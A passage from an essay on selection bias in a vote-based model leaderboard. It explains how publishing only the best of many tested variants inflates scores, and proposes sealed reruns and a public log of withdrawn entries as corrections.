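Limiting the number of variants removes only part of the expected excess. Cutting the number of equally good variants from 27 to 3 reduces it from 2.00 standard deviations to 0.85, which is still more than 9 points with 1,000 votes per variant. Collecting 27,000 votes per variant would reduce it more, but that takes time on a site where visitors' votes are split among many models.

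A sealed rerun is the best way to correct the score itself. Organisers can rerun the evaluation on questions they have never used, as Kaggle does for its final rankings, or with votes cast only after the model's release. They must fix the model version beforehand and publish the result whatever it is. Otherwise, the developer can repeat the rerun until the model scores well, which is a form of optional stopping. Organisers can show a provisional score until the rerun is finished, so the delay need not keep a new model off the leaderboard.

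A log of withdrawn entries takes little work to keep and makes the remaining scores easier to judge. If readers know that a company tested 27 variants with 1,000 votes each and published only the best, they can estimate that up to about 22 points of its score could be luck. Subtracting all 22 points would be too much if the variants differed in quality or the company chose one for other reasons. Without the log, readers can't estimate the correction. Developers who worry about secrecy could let the organisers publish the number and dates of the tests but keep the code names and scores private until the model's release.
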